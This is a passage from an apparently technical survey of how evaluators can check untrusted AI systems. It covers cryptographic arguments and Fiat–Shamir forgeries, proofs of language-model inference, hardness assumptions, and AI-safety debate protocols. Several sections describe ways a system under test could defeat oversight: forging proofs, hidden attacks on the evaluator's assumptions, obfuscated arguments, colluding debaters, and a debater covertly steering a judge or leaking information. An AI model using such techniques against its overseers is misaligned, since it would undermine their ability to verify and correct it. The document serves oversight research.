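A statistically sound proof is unlikely to be as short as the conversation in Kilian's protocol, whose length grows only as a power of log n for n switches. If the verifier announces its random challenges openly and the whole conversation takes c bits, a computer could work out the best possible prover's chance of success by going through all 2^c conversations. In a statistically sound proof, that chance would show whether the claim is true, so a conversation as short as Kilian's would make it possible to solve satisfiability far faster than any known algorithm does. Kilian's protocol gives no such algorithm because the best possible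 prover could find collisions and succeed with false claims too.

Kilian's protocol also covers more computations than the doubly efficient proofs, which work only for computations with few layers or little memory. This is because the prover can record every step of a computation, then rewrite that record and commit to it.

### Replacing the verifier's questions with a hash

Kilian's verifier has to exchange messages with the prover. Silvio Micali removed this requirement in *Computationally Sound Proofs* by having the prover hash the root and use the result to select the positions. The prover can then publish one file for anyone to check at any time.

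However, a forger can now practise in private. It can write a false text, see which positions the hash selects, and change one bit if the checks fail. Each change gives a new root and new positions at a cost of about 40 hashes. With twenty checks, about a million attempts are enough, which takes a computer a few seconds. Micali's version therefore needs more checks:

| Evidence that a setting of a billion switches works | Amount sent | Verifier's work, apart from reading the rules | What a forger needs |
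|---|---|---|---|
| The setting itself | 125 MB | One pass through the setting | Nothing would suffice |
| Kilian's protocol, 20 checks | 77 kB | 2,400 hashes | A collision, or one-in-a-million luck |
| Micali's version, 128 checks | 490 kB | 15,360 hashes | A collision, or about 2¹²⁸ attempts |

Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced this use of a hash in 1986, and it works for any protocol in which the verifier only sends random numbers. In sum-check, for example, each challenge becomes a hash of the claim and the messages so far. With hashed challenges, the three-variable example in the previous section would be easy to cheat, because its arithmetic uses only 101 numbers. A prover who wants to claim a sum of 11 has 101 false lines that pass the first check. By hashing each one in private, the prover has about a 63 per cent chance of finding a line that crosses the true line at the challenge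 its hash produces.

Practical systems make this search much harder. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws these challenges from about 2¹²⁴ numbers. The prover must also solve a puzzle that takes about a billion attempts before learning which positions to reveal, so each attempt at forgery requires that much more computation.

Cryptographers can prove that the Fiat–Shamir step is secure if the hash function behaves like a random oracle, which gives every new input an independent random output. A real hash function is a short public program, and a forger can use its code. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that this difference matters for a standard argument protocol that uses the layered-circuit method of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*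 (2026), they construct, for every hash function, a circuit for which the non-interactive version accepts a false statement.

The circuit contains the hash function, so it can compute the sum-check challenge and set its values so that the false and true polynomials agree at that point. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed how to rewrite any circuit as one that computes the same function but allows a false proof. Testing a circuit's outputs therefore cannot show that it is safe to use with this protocol.

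Researchers disagree about how artificial this attack is. Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, calls the situation "still highly contrived", but adds that the result rules out a general proof of security for Fiat–Shamir. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, describes the affected protocols as natural, unlike earlier examples designed to fail. Both descriptions are fair, since people use the protocol in practice but would have no honest reason to use the attacking circuit. The danger is greatest when the party under test supplies the circuit.

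An evaluator who questions an AI system directly can avoid the problem by drawing their own challenges. Fiat–Shamir is useful mainly when many people need to check the same proof, or to check it later.

### Proving what a neural network computed

A company that runs a language model can use a cryptographic argument to prove which model produced a reply. It first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, such as the root of a hash tree. For each reply, it then proves that the committed weights produce that text from the user's prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests using such proofs to catch a routing service that secretly substitutes another model, or an attacker who alters the reply on its way to the user.

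The proofs still require a lot of computation, but the models they cover have grown quickly. The figures below come from Solberg, from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which measured the older system zkLLM, and from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), which measured DeepProve.

| System | Model | Parameters | Tokens | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
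| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | – | 388 s |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | – | About 22 s on a CPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 | 526 s on 32 CPU threads |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s on one GPU |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 passages of 1,024 | About 220 s on one GPU |

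The hardware and the exact statements being proved differ, so the times are not a ranking. Solberg calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token. Producing a proof with Sable still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Pogorelec (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for Anthropic's FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

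Checking Sable's proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Running a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,096 tokens takes roughly 260 trillion arithmetic operations, or about seven hours on a single core doing ten billion operations a second. Someone with a suitable GPU and the weights could rerun the model in about two seconds, so the proof is useful to people who have neither.

The proof must cover an exact calculation, but rounding means that the result of ordinary inference can change with the hardware or the order of additions. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. On a standard text collection, this version's most likely next token matches the original model's at 86.3 per cent of positions. A user with a valid proof knows what the whole-number version computed, but needs separate tests to learn how closely it follows the original.

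Sable's arithmetic also has to stay within limits because it uses remainders after division by a prime close to 2³¹. If the true total in some step could exceed that prime, a wrong total with the same remainder would pass the check. Solberg rules this out by proving limits on every quantity.

Some methods give up part of the guarantee to save time. *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to a record of the network's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along selected paths through the network. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. But this record lacks the PCP encoding, which spreads any error over the whole text, so a random path can easily miss an error that affects only a few values.

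Proofs can also expose weights that a company wants to keep secret. Solberg estimates that Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 uses, because each proof discloses a little about the calculation. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, but each proof checks only one token by default, and FlashProve does not check the random choices a model makes when it samples its replies.

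A valid proof helps an evaluator who has already examined a model and wants to be sure that the same model is answering users. It does not show that a reply is true or safe, since the owner of a model with a backdoor can produce valid proofs too.

### Faster algorithms without practical attacks

An AI system under test may be able to attack the assumptions behind the test. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 shows how suddenly AI can overturn a trusted assumption, although this one did not directly protect any deployed system. The hypothesis held that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for satisfiability with three switches per rule needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some inputs with n switches. Lance Fortnow describes the result on his blog in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For n switches and m rules, OpenAI's algorithm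 takes time

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The algorithm works for any fixed number of switches per rule, so it also refutes a stronger version of the hypothesis, which concerned longer rules. It can count the working settings as well as decide whether one exists. Anthropic released its own proof within hours, and simpler ones soon followed. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one that appeared a month later.

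The improvement over exhaustive search grows very slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent is about 0.97n for a million switches and 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰. Szeider took the constants into account and calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input a computer could store.

Fortnow also explains why the result does not speed up every problem in NP. Any such problem can be translated into satisfiability, but the translation may need many more switches. If a problem of size n needs n² switches, for example, the new algorithm takes far more than 2ⁿ steps. The best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) steps for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total, and roughly 2ⁿ for the Traveling Salesman problem. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving satisfiability in 2^(n^o(1))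 steps, and the OpenAI algorithm is not close to that.

Hash functions are safe from the new algorithm for a similar reason. Describing one 256-bit hash calculation as a list of rules takes tens of thousands of switches. With 30,000 switches, even an algorithm that took only 2^(n/100) steps for n switches would need 2³⁰⁰ steps, far more than the 2¹²⁸ hashes needed to find a collision by the general method.

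The refutation does remove support from some results about evaluators. The hypothesis implied that finding k mutually connected points among n points takes time that grows roughly as n^k. Dwork, Kim and colleagues used a related assumption about counting such groups to show that a predictor may need far more computation than the tests it has to pass. As Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true, but researchers now have to assume them separately. The hypothesis also implied that a statistically sound proof for satisfiability with open challenges needs a conversation whose length grows in proportion to n. That lower bound is no longer established either, although nobody has found a shorter proof.

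Cryptographers soon applied the new counting methods to elliptic curves, which protect much of the internet's traffic. An elliptic curve comes with a rule for adding points. Anyone can add a known point to itself k times with a few hundred operations, even when k has 256 binary digits. Finding k from the result, the discrete logarithm problem, takes about 2¹²⁸ operations by the best general method. kjfriedo, in *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, reports that Akshima, Kiltz and other researchers in Bochum posted an algorithm with an expected running time of

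2^O(b / (log b)^(1/4))

for curves over a b-bit prime field. It gives no concrete cost for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, and nobody has publicly recovered a private key with it. If the hidden constant were 1, the formula would give about 2¹⁵² steps for 256 bits, more than the old method needs.

A second paper, from Zhejiang University, removed the algorithm's use of random choices. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, Kanno worked through the paper's procedure for P-256 and found that one exhaustive step alone takes far more computation than the standard attack. Kanno sees no reason in the paper to lower the curve's estimated security, but did not assess whether a different way of counting could make the method faster.

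### Practical attacks and undisclosed weaknesses

The attack on HAWK affected an actual design at its intended key sizes. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the scheme's key strength. Halving 128-bit strength, for example, reduces the work of an attack from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, before anyone had deployed it.

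On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In its notice, which Tsai quotes, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it did not name the systems.

Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The reason is that the NSA lists these curves among the algorithms to look for but still allows RSA and the larger curve P-384 as temporary measures. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the notice mentions no advance in quantum hardware. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with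 keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack.

Officials confirmed the discovery but played down the immediate danger. In a joint statement quoted by Valsorda, US agencies said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and that the real measure of readiness is now the ability to replace algorithms quickly.

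Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that their findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, because those standards rest on different mathematics. Both companies are moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods, so outsiders cannot yet check how far the weaknesses extend. The statement covers only these findings, and nobody has proved that the problems behind the NIST standards are hard to solve.

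An elliptic-curve attack would threaten some proofs of inference more than others. Sable and FlashProve commit to data with hash trees, but zkLLM uses pairing-based cryptography, which is built on elliptic curves. Valsorda notes that pairing-based cryptography is also on the NSA's list. A forger who could calculate discrete logarithms on zkLLM's curve could break its commitments and prove false claims about a model's output.

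The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption. Later attacks don't undermine proofs in the same way, because an argument that an evaluator checked before anyone could break its assumptions remains good evidence. However, a system under test, or its developer, may already have an attack that the evaluator does not know about.

### Proofs that some problems are hard

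AI systems have also proved lower bounds, which show that no algorithm of a certain kind can solve a problem quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The proofs show that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix, although it is enough for the determinant.

This theorem does not provide a one-way function or show that P differs from NP. It covers only calculations that add and multiply, while a computer can also examine the individual digits of its numbers and act on them. Even a proof that P differs from NP would show only that some inputs are hard, whereas a one-way function must be hard to reverse on most random inputs. It must also be easy to compute forward, so that a person can create a hard puzzle and its solution together. The permanent offers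 no obvious way to do this, because the person setting the puzzle would also struggle to calculate the answer.

In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long, along with new algorithms that break cryptographic systems in current use. Both could happen, because a cryptographic system may depend on a problem much easier than the hardest ones in NP.

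Another OpenAI result that Aaronson describes gives evaluators a small advantage without a hardness assumption. It proves that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 additions and multiplications. Checking a claimed product C = AB takes only about 3n² multiplications. The evaluator draws a random list of numbers r, calculates Br, then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr. If it draws each number from a million possibilities, a false product passes with probability at most one in a million. The ratio of multiplying work to checking work grows only as the fourth root of n, so for n = 100 million, n^2.25 is 100 times n².

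### Which guarantees depend on hardness assumptions

Many of the guarantees in the earlier sections hold no matter what new algorithms people discover. If a result depends on a hardness assumption, breaking that assumption can help either the forger or the evaluator.

| Result | What it assumes about computation | If the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying claimed factors, program checking, the linearity test | Nothing | – |
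| Sum-check, doubly efficient proofs, proofs with separate provers | Nothing | – |
| Fortnow and Vohra's diagonal test | The forecaster has less time than the evaluator | An ignorant forecaster could pass |
| Their factoring test | Factoring is hard | An ignorant forecaster could pass |
| Their PSPACE test | Some problem in PSPACE has no fast randomised algorithm | An ignorant forecaster could pass |
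| Cryptographic pseudorandom generators | One-way functions exist | An efficient test could expose the output |
| Kilian's protocol | Collisions are hard to find | A prover could change its text after seeing the questions |
| Non-interactive arguments | The same or a similar assumption, and a hash can safely replace random challenges | A forger could publish proofs of false claims |

Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, question whether it is prudent to supervise powerful AI with arguments that rest on unproved assumptions when AI is increasingly scrutinizing those assumptions. Their protocol uses no cryptography. It replaces the hash tree with the verifier's ability to return a model to a saved state, so that the model's answer to one question cannot depend on the other questions.

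## Debate between two strong systems before a weak judge

Debate relies on a second AI system that gains by exposing the first one's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the point on which the two end up disagreeing. It needs no cryptography either. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly.

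Two systems, Alice and Bob, see a question and each give an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. In one example, they are asked where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or weather, because each statement has to answer the one before it. A debate follows only one of the many possible lines of argument, so it can be short even when a full comparison would be very long.

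The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

### Disputing a sum by halves

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 0 to 63. The true answer is 18, but Alice claims 19. In each round, Alice splits the disputed range in half and gives a count for each half, and Bob names a half whose count is wrong.

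| Round | Disputed range | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the halves | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–63 | 19 | 18 | 11 + 8 | 32–63 |
| 2 | 32–63 | 8 | 7 | 4 + 4 | 48–63 |
| 3 | 48–63 | 4 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 48–55 |
| 4 | 48–55 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 | 48–51 |
| 5 | 48–51 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 48–49 |
| 6 | 48–49 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 49 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count in dispute, and finally that 49 is 7 × 7 and so not prime. Wherever Alice puts the extra prime, two counts that add up to a false total can't both be right, so Bob can always name a false one. If Alice had counted correctly, Bob would have had no false count to name and would have lost.

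The debate takes six rounds because 64 is 2⁶. A debate over how many primes have up to 1,000 binary digits would take 1,000 rounds. The judge would do 1,000 additions and test one number for primality, while the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need about 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

Sum-check also verifies long sums, but it has only one prover, so the verifier needs random challenges and a formula that works for numbers outside the original sum. A debate judge needs neither, because Bob knows where the error is. Without Bob, a judge who picked halves at random would reach the number 49 one time in 64.

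### Debate and PSPACE

Alice and Bob can dispute a long computation in the same way. Alice states what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point and at the end, and Bob says which half contains an error. After 60 rounds, a dispute about 2⁶⁰ steps (roughly a billion billion) narrows to one step. A computation that uses M bits of memory can pass through at most 2^M states before it repeats, so about M rounds are always enough. A polynomial-time judge can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly.

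Debate cannot decide problems outside PSPACE, for the same reason that interactive proofs cannot. The switch-setting game from the first section is a debate in which the judge only checks the final setting against the rules.

A single prover can also convince a polynomial-time verifier of anything in PSPACE, but that guarantee can fail when a step of the computation consults human judgement. The guarantee for debate still holds, because if the dispute depends on whether a competent lawyer would approve a certain clause, the judge can ask a lawyer. The debate result relativizes, meaning it holds even when the computation consults an arbitrary oracle. Chen and colleagues give this as the reason researchers turned to debate.

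### Honest debaters with limited computing power

To name the false half, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. For numbers with 1,000 binary digits, no real system could count them. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses this problem with debates in which the honest side needs only polynomial time and still wins against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

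In the simplest method, Alice writes out all T steps of a computation, Bob names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find an error by carrying out the same T steps. Where a step calls for human judgement, Alice and Bob each predict what a person would say, and only the judge asks a real person. A review that involves a million judgements can then require a real person to make only one.

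Some of these debates use cross-examination, where participants can question non-communicating copies of each debater, like the separate provers in an interactive proof. With a language model, this only involves running the model again without the earlier messages. The table gives the resources required, up to constant factors, where l is the length of a question to the human.

| What the debate checks | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
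|---|---|---|---|
| T steps using memory S | T log T | S log T | Constant |
| T steps, with cross-examination | T log T | l log T | Constant |
| The same, when human answers vary at random | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The last row covers questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study because it has a clear methodological flaw. She has to state the probability that a human rater would agree, say 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many raters and compares the result with 3/4.

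If Bob doesn't dispute Alice's claim, each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines whether the review treats the study as flawed. If Alice drew the number alone, Alice could choose a series of answers that each looked plausible but together led to a very unlikely conclusion. Irving and colleagues had left this problem open.

The quantity K measures how much small errors in these probabilities can affect the conclusion. A computation M is K-Lipschitz at an oracle O if, for every other oracle O′,

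|Pr[M accepts with O] − Pr[M accepts with O′]| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ on any question),

whatever the input. Suppose M accepts only if 1,000 separate judgements are all favourable. If each is favourable with probability 99.9 per cent, M accepts 37 per cent of the time, but at 99.8 per cent it accepts only 14 per cent of the time. An error of a tenth of a point changes the result by 23 points, so K is above 230. The method saves human judgements only when K is well below √T, which is about 32 here. If M instead picked one of the 1,000 questions at random and returned the answer, K would be about 1.

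Even then, the constant factor is large. With K = 1, the judge in the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A tighter analysis would probably reduce this number, but the judge would still need many answers because the protocol requires an accuracy of about a sixth of a percentage point.

The honest debater also has to write out or check the whole argument in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a model may have learned shortcuts that take far fewer steps than any version a person could follow. If a model uses 1,000 shortcuts and each takes 1,000 steps to justify to a person, writing everything out takes a million steps. A two-stage debate would take only about 2,000, because Alice would list the shortcuts, Bob would name a wrong one, and Alice would justify only that one. But Bob may be unable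 to tell which shortcut is wrong.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that, in debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number. A fast test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest Alice claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number X and that there are none above it. Bob knows that at least one claim is false, but reliably identifying a false one would amount to factoring the number. If Alice keeps halving the range, Bob has to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row.

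Barnes and Christiano also describe a general recipe. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement that both debaters think is equally likely to be true or false. Alice argues for F in two steps:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one step is false. If A is false, the first step fails. If A is true, the second step fails because F is false. Alice can defend either step by splitting it again with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 statements, exactly one of them false. A judge who checks 100 of them at random has about a 10 per cent chance of finding the false one.

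An honest argument may also have 1,024 statements that all need to be true. A dishonest Bob can say that one of them is probably false but that he doesn't know which, and an honest Bob would say the same about Alice's false argument. The judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example to defeat a real debate, since an honest debater could explain why nobody would expect to find a factor by chance. The physics questions worried them more, because the false steps looked like ones an honest debater would use. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they had studied. They concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only claims in the class MA. Such claims have proofs short enough for a debater to write out in full, and the judge can check these proofs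 using coin tosses.

One possible remedy is for Bob to test whether Alice can solve the kind of problem Alice relies on. Bob does this by building a similar problem with a known solution and giving it to Alice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes cases where this works and where it fails.

### Estimating instead of refuting

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into q smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability of each possible combination of true and false claims. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims to debate further and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The process repeats for d levels, until a human judges the last claim.

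Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the original to hold, and neither side knows which one is false. Bob says that the original claim is certainly false, that exactly one of the subclaims is false, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90 per cent is too low, and a human judges whether that subclaim is true. Alice gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Her average gain is also zero if she says "too high". To gain on average, she would have to know something about where the mistake is.

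Alice also earns a reward in each round for showing that Bob's new estimates contradict the previous estimate. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice can recover early losses when a lying Bob finally has to contradict itself or a human judgement.

Bob's estimates are a version of the outcome-indistinguishable forecasts described earlier. On average over the questions, Alice can't tell outcomes drawn from them from the true ones. Bob needs a circuit of size proportional to

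q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question, η is the average reward that Bob may let Alice gain unfairly, and each gate may consult Alice's strategy. Going from two smaller claims at each level to ten multiplies this by about 84 million. The proof also shows only that such a Bob exists. Its construction corrects Bob's estimates using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find a good Bob some other way.

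The method works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A majority vote in which two thirds of the answers are yes has ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs 100 claims all to be true, ρ is 100, and a dishonest Bob can call the conclusion false while still giving each true claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only one point, so Alice has little to gain by challenging it. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument, so the protocol has to treat the two arguments alike, and it rejects both. A truthful Alice can therefore lose if her argument is unstable, though instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice.

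An honest Alice with a stable argument, who can answer every smaller question correctly, has an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If Alice's original answers are right on a fraction c of questions, a suitable Bob can hold her average reward to at most c/ρ^(d+1) + η. This guarantee is weaker than the one for doubly efficient debate. It holds only on average over questions, so Alice may lie successfully on some of them. It also describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Bob chooses his strategy in response to Alice's. Bob therefore has the advantage of an evaluator who sees the forger before designing the test, and a Bob fitted to one Alice may fail against another. In July 2026 three of the paper's authors corrected an error in its main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

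### Sampling the claims that matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a newer protocol that gives a guarantee for every question. Alice splits a claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes or picks one of the smaller claims at random to debate further.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published studies support a finding, and that a majority is enough. If most of the studies are actually against it, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, so a randomly chosen claim has at least a 17/66 chance of being false, or just over a quarter. If Alice says that only 50 studies support the finding, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and Bob has a 1 in 50 chance of picking it. With a sensitivity limit of 4 agreed in advance, Alice would lose for relying on such a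 narrow majority.

For other rules, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ in prover–estimator debate. In the example, Bob gives each of the 66 studies a weight of 1/17, for a sum of about 3.9. He then picks claims with probabilities proportional to their weights.

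With three levels of 99 claims each and a sensitivity of 4, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false conclusion. Three hundred runs catch it more than 99 per cent of the time and take 300 human judgements, whereas checking everything would take 970,299. In general, the number of runs grows as ρ^d, where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of levels. Honesty is a dominant strategy, so neither side has to know how the other plays.

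Bob only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the claims, not which claims are false. For a rule as simple as majority vote, a short program could play Bob's part, so the judge wouldn't need a second strong system.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the final questions are all different, any checker needs a number of answers proportional to ρ^d. Doubly efficient debate needs only a constant number of human judgements, which is consistent with the lower bound because the bound also includes the answers that Bob predicts, and Bob may have to predict all of them.

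### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read when the debaters have unlimited computing power. To check a circuit with 2²⁰ (about a million) gates, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob gives the number of a wrong one. The judge reads the 20 bits of that number, then the gate's value and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits in total.

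Applying this method to the judge's own calculations shows that the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question. The problems that debate can settle by reading this few bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly larger class that also allows the computer some fixed advice for each input length. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, or at least log₂ n − 3 if the judge tosses coins.

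The paper concludes that a million-bit question takes only about 20 queries, however complex the problem. But its theorems give 20 as a minimum for questions that depend on every bit. If the judge's calculation takes n³ gates, where n is the number of bits in the question, the same method needs 63 queries. The judge uses most of the queried bits only to find where to look, so they are not separate human judgements.

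### A correct verdict from a steered judge

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways nobody intended. For example, a debater reviewing the caffeine research could win with accurate criticisms chosen to make the judge distrust a particular laboratory. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a simple mathematical version of this problem in the debate about varying human answers.

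The judge in that debate has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities. Alice can use this margin to shift the probabilities slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question. Small shifts don't affect Alice's chance of winning. One small shift reveals almost nothing, but the information grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Doubling the size of the shift roughly quadruples the information, until the transcript fully reveals the fact.

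Holland and colleagues reduce the problem by having Bob also look for errors that persist over several rounds. This limits steady shifts but gives the judge more work, and the transcript could still reveal other information.

### Testing the assumptions

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally able systems, at least one of which is truthful. The protocols differ in how much they ask of the honest side:

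| Protocol | What the honest side must do | Dishonest opponent's computing power | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Find the false part in every round, whatever computation that takes | Unlimited | Every question |
| Doubly efficient debate | Carry out every step in a form people can check | Unlimited | Every question |
| Prover–estimator debate | Alice answers every smaller question; Bob uses more computation than Alice | Unlimited for Bob, limited for Alice | Average over questions |
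| Sensitivity sampling | Alice answers every smaller question; Bob calculates weights and samples | Unlimited | Every question, after about ρ^d runs |

Equal ability matters most in the original form of debate, where a stronger Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same network for both sides. This makes them equally able, but one side's task can still be harder, as with obfuscated arguments. In doubly efficient debate, a stronger liar has no advantage because Bob can check every step.

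The need for a truthful debater is harder to remove. Guan and colleagues compare it to having one of the powerful systems on the verifier's side. Advocates of debate reply that Bob doesn't have to value honesty, because he wins by exposing a lie. But if Bob shares Alice's mistake, or the two systems cooperate, nobody objects and the judge accepts a count of 19 primes. Training may also be unstable. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems become honest and lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, so the first to lie again wins. Guan and colleagues, like Chen and colleagues, do without a truthful second system for computations that tolerate some wrong human answers.

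Lying is harder than refuting a lie for some arguments but not for others. Work on doubly efficient debate proves that it is harder when an honest debater can write out the argument in full and, if human answers vary, when the argument's conclusion is fairly stable under that variation. Obfuscated arguments are counterexamples when the debaters can explore only part of a much longer argument.

The theorems also assume that the judge's answers to the final questions are right, or at least vary around the right probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. Even rare mistakes could matter a great deal, because Alice chooses how to split the claim and can lead the dispute towards them. In the prime-counting debate, a judge who believed that 57 was prime would let Alice count it as the extra prime and win. A vote among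 several judges would help only if most of them knew that 57 is 3 × 19.

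## One untrusted system, with human judgement as an oracle

A verifier with only one system to question has to find any false step itself, without the opponent who would point it out in a debate. Asking a person to judge every step would be impractical. In July 2026, Chen and colleagues showed that a few human judgements can be enough, as long as a false conclusion always needs many false steps.

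### Guarantees that hold for every oracle

Chen and colleagues model a task as a computation that can consult an oracle, such as a lawyer whose judgements follow no known formula. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees still hold when the computation, the prover and the verifier can all consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because the sum-check protocol needs answers at numbers that don't correspond to any real question.

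The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, claims that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team offers this as a rule of thumb, and it has exceptions. Some useful claims involve no human judgement, such as the claim that a particular model produced a reply. A result that does not relativize fails for some oracle, but it may still hold when the oracle is human judgement. The usual counterexample is a random oracle, whose answer to one question gives no information about its other answers. People are more predictable. A lawyer who rejects a clause, for example, will probably reject a near copy of it.

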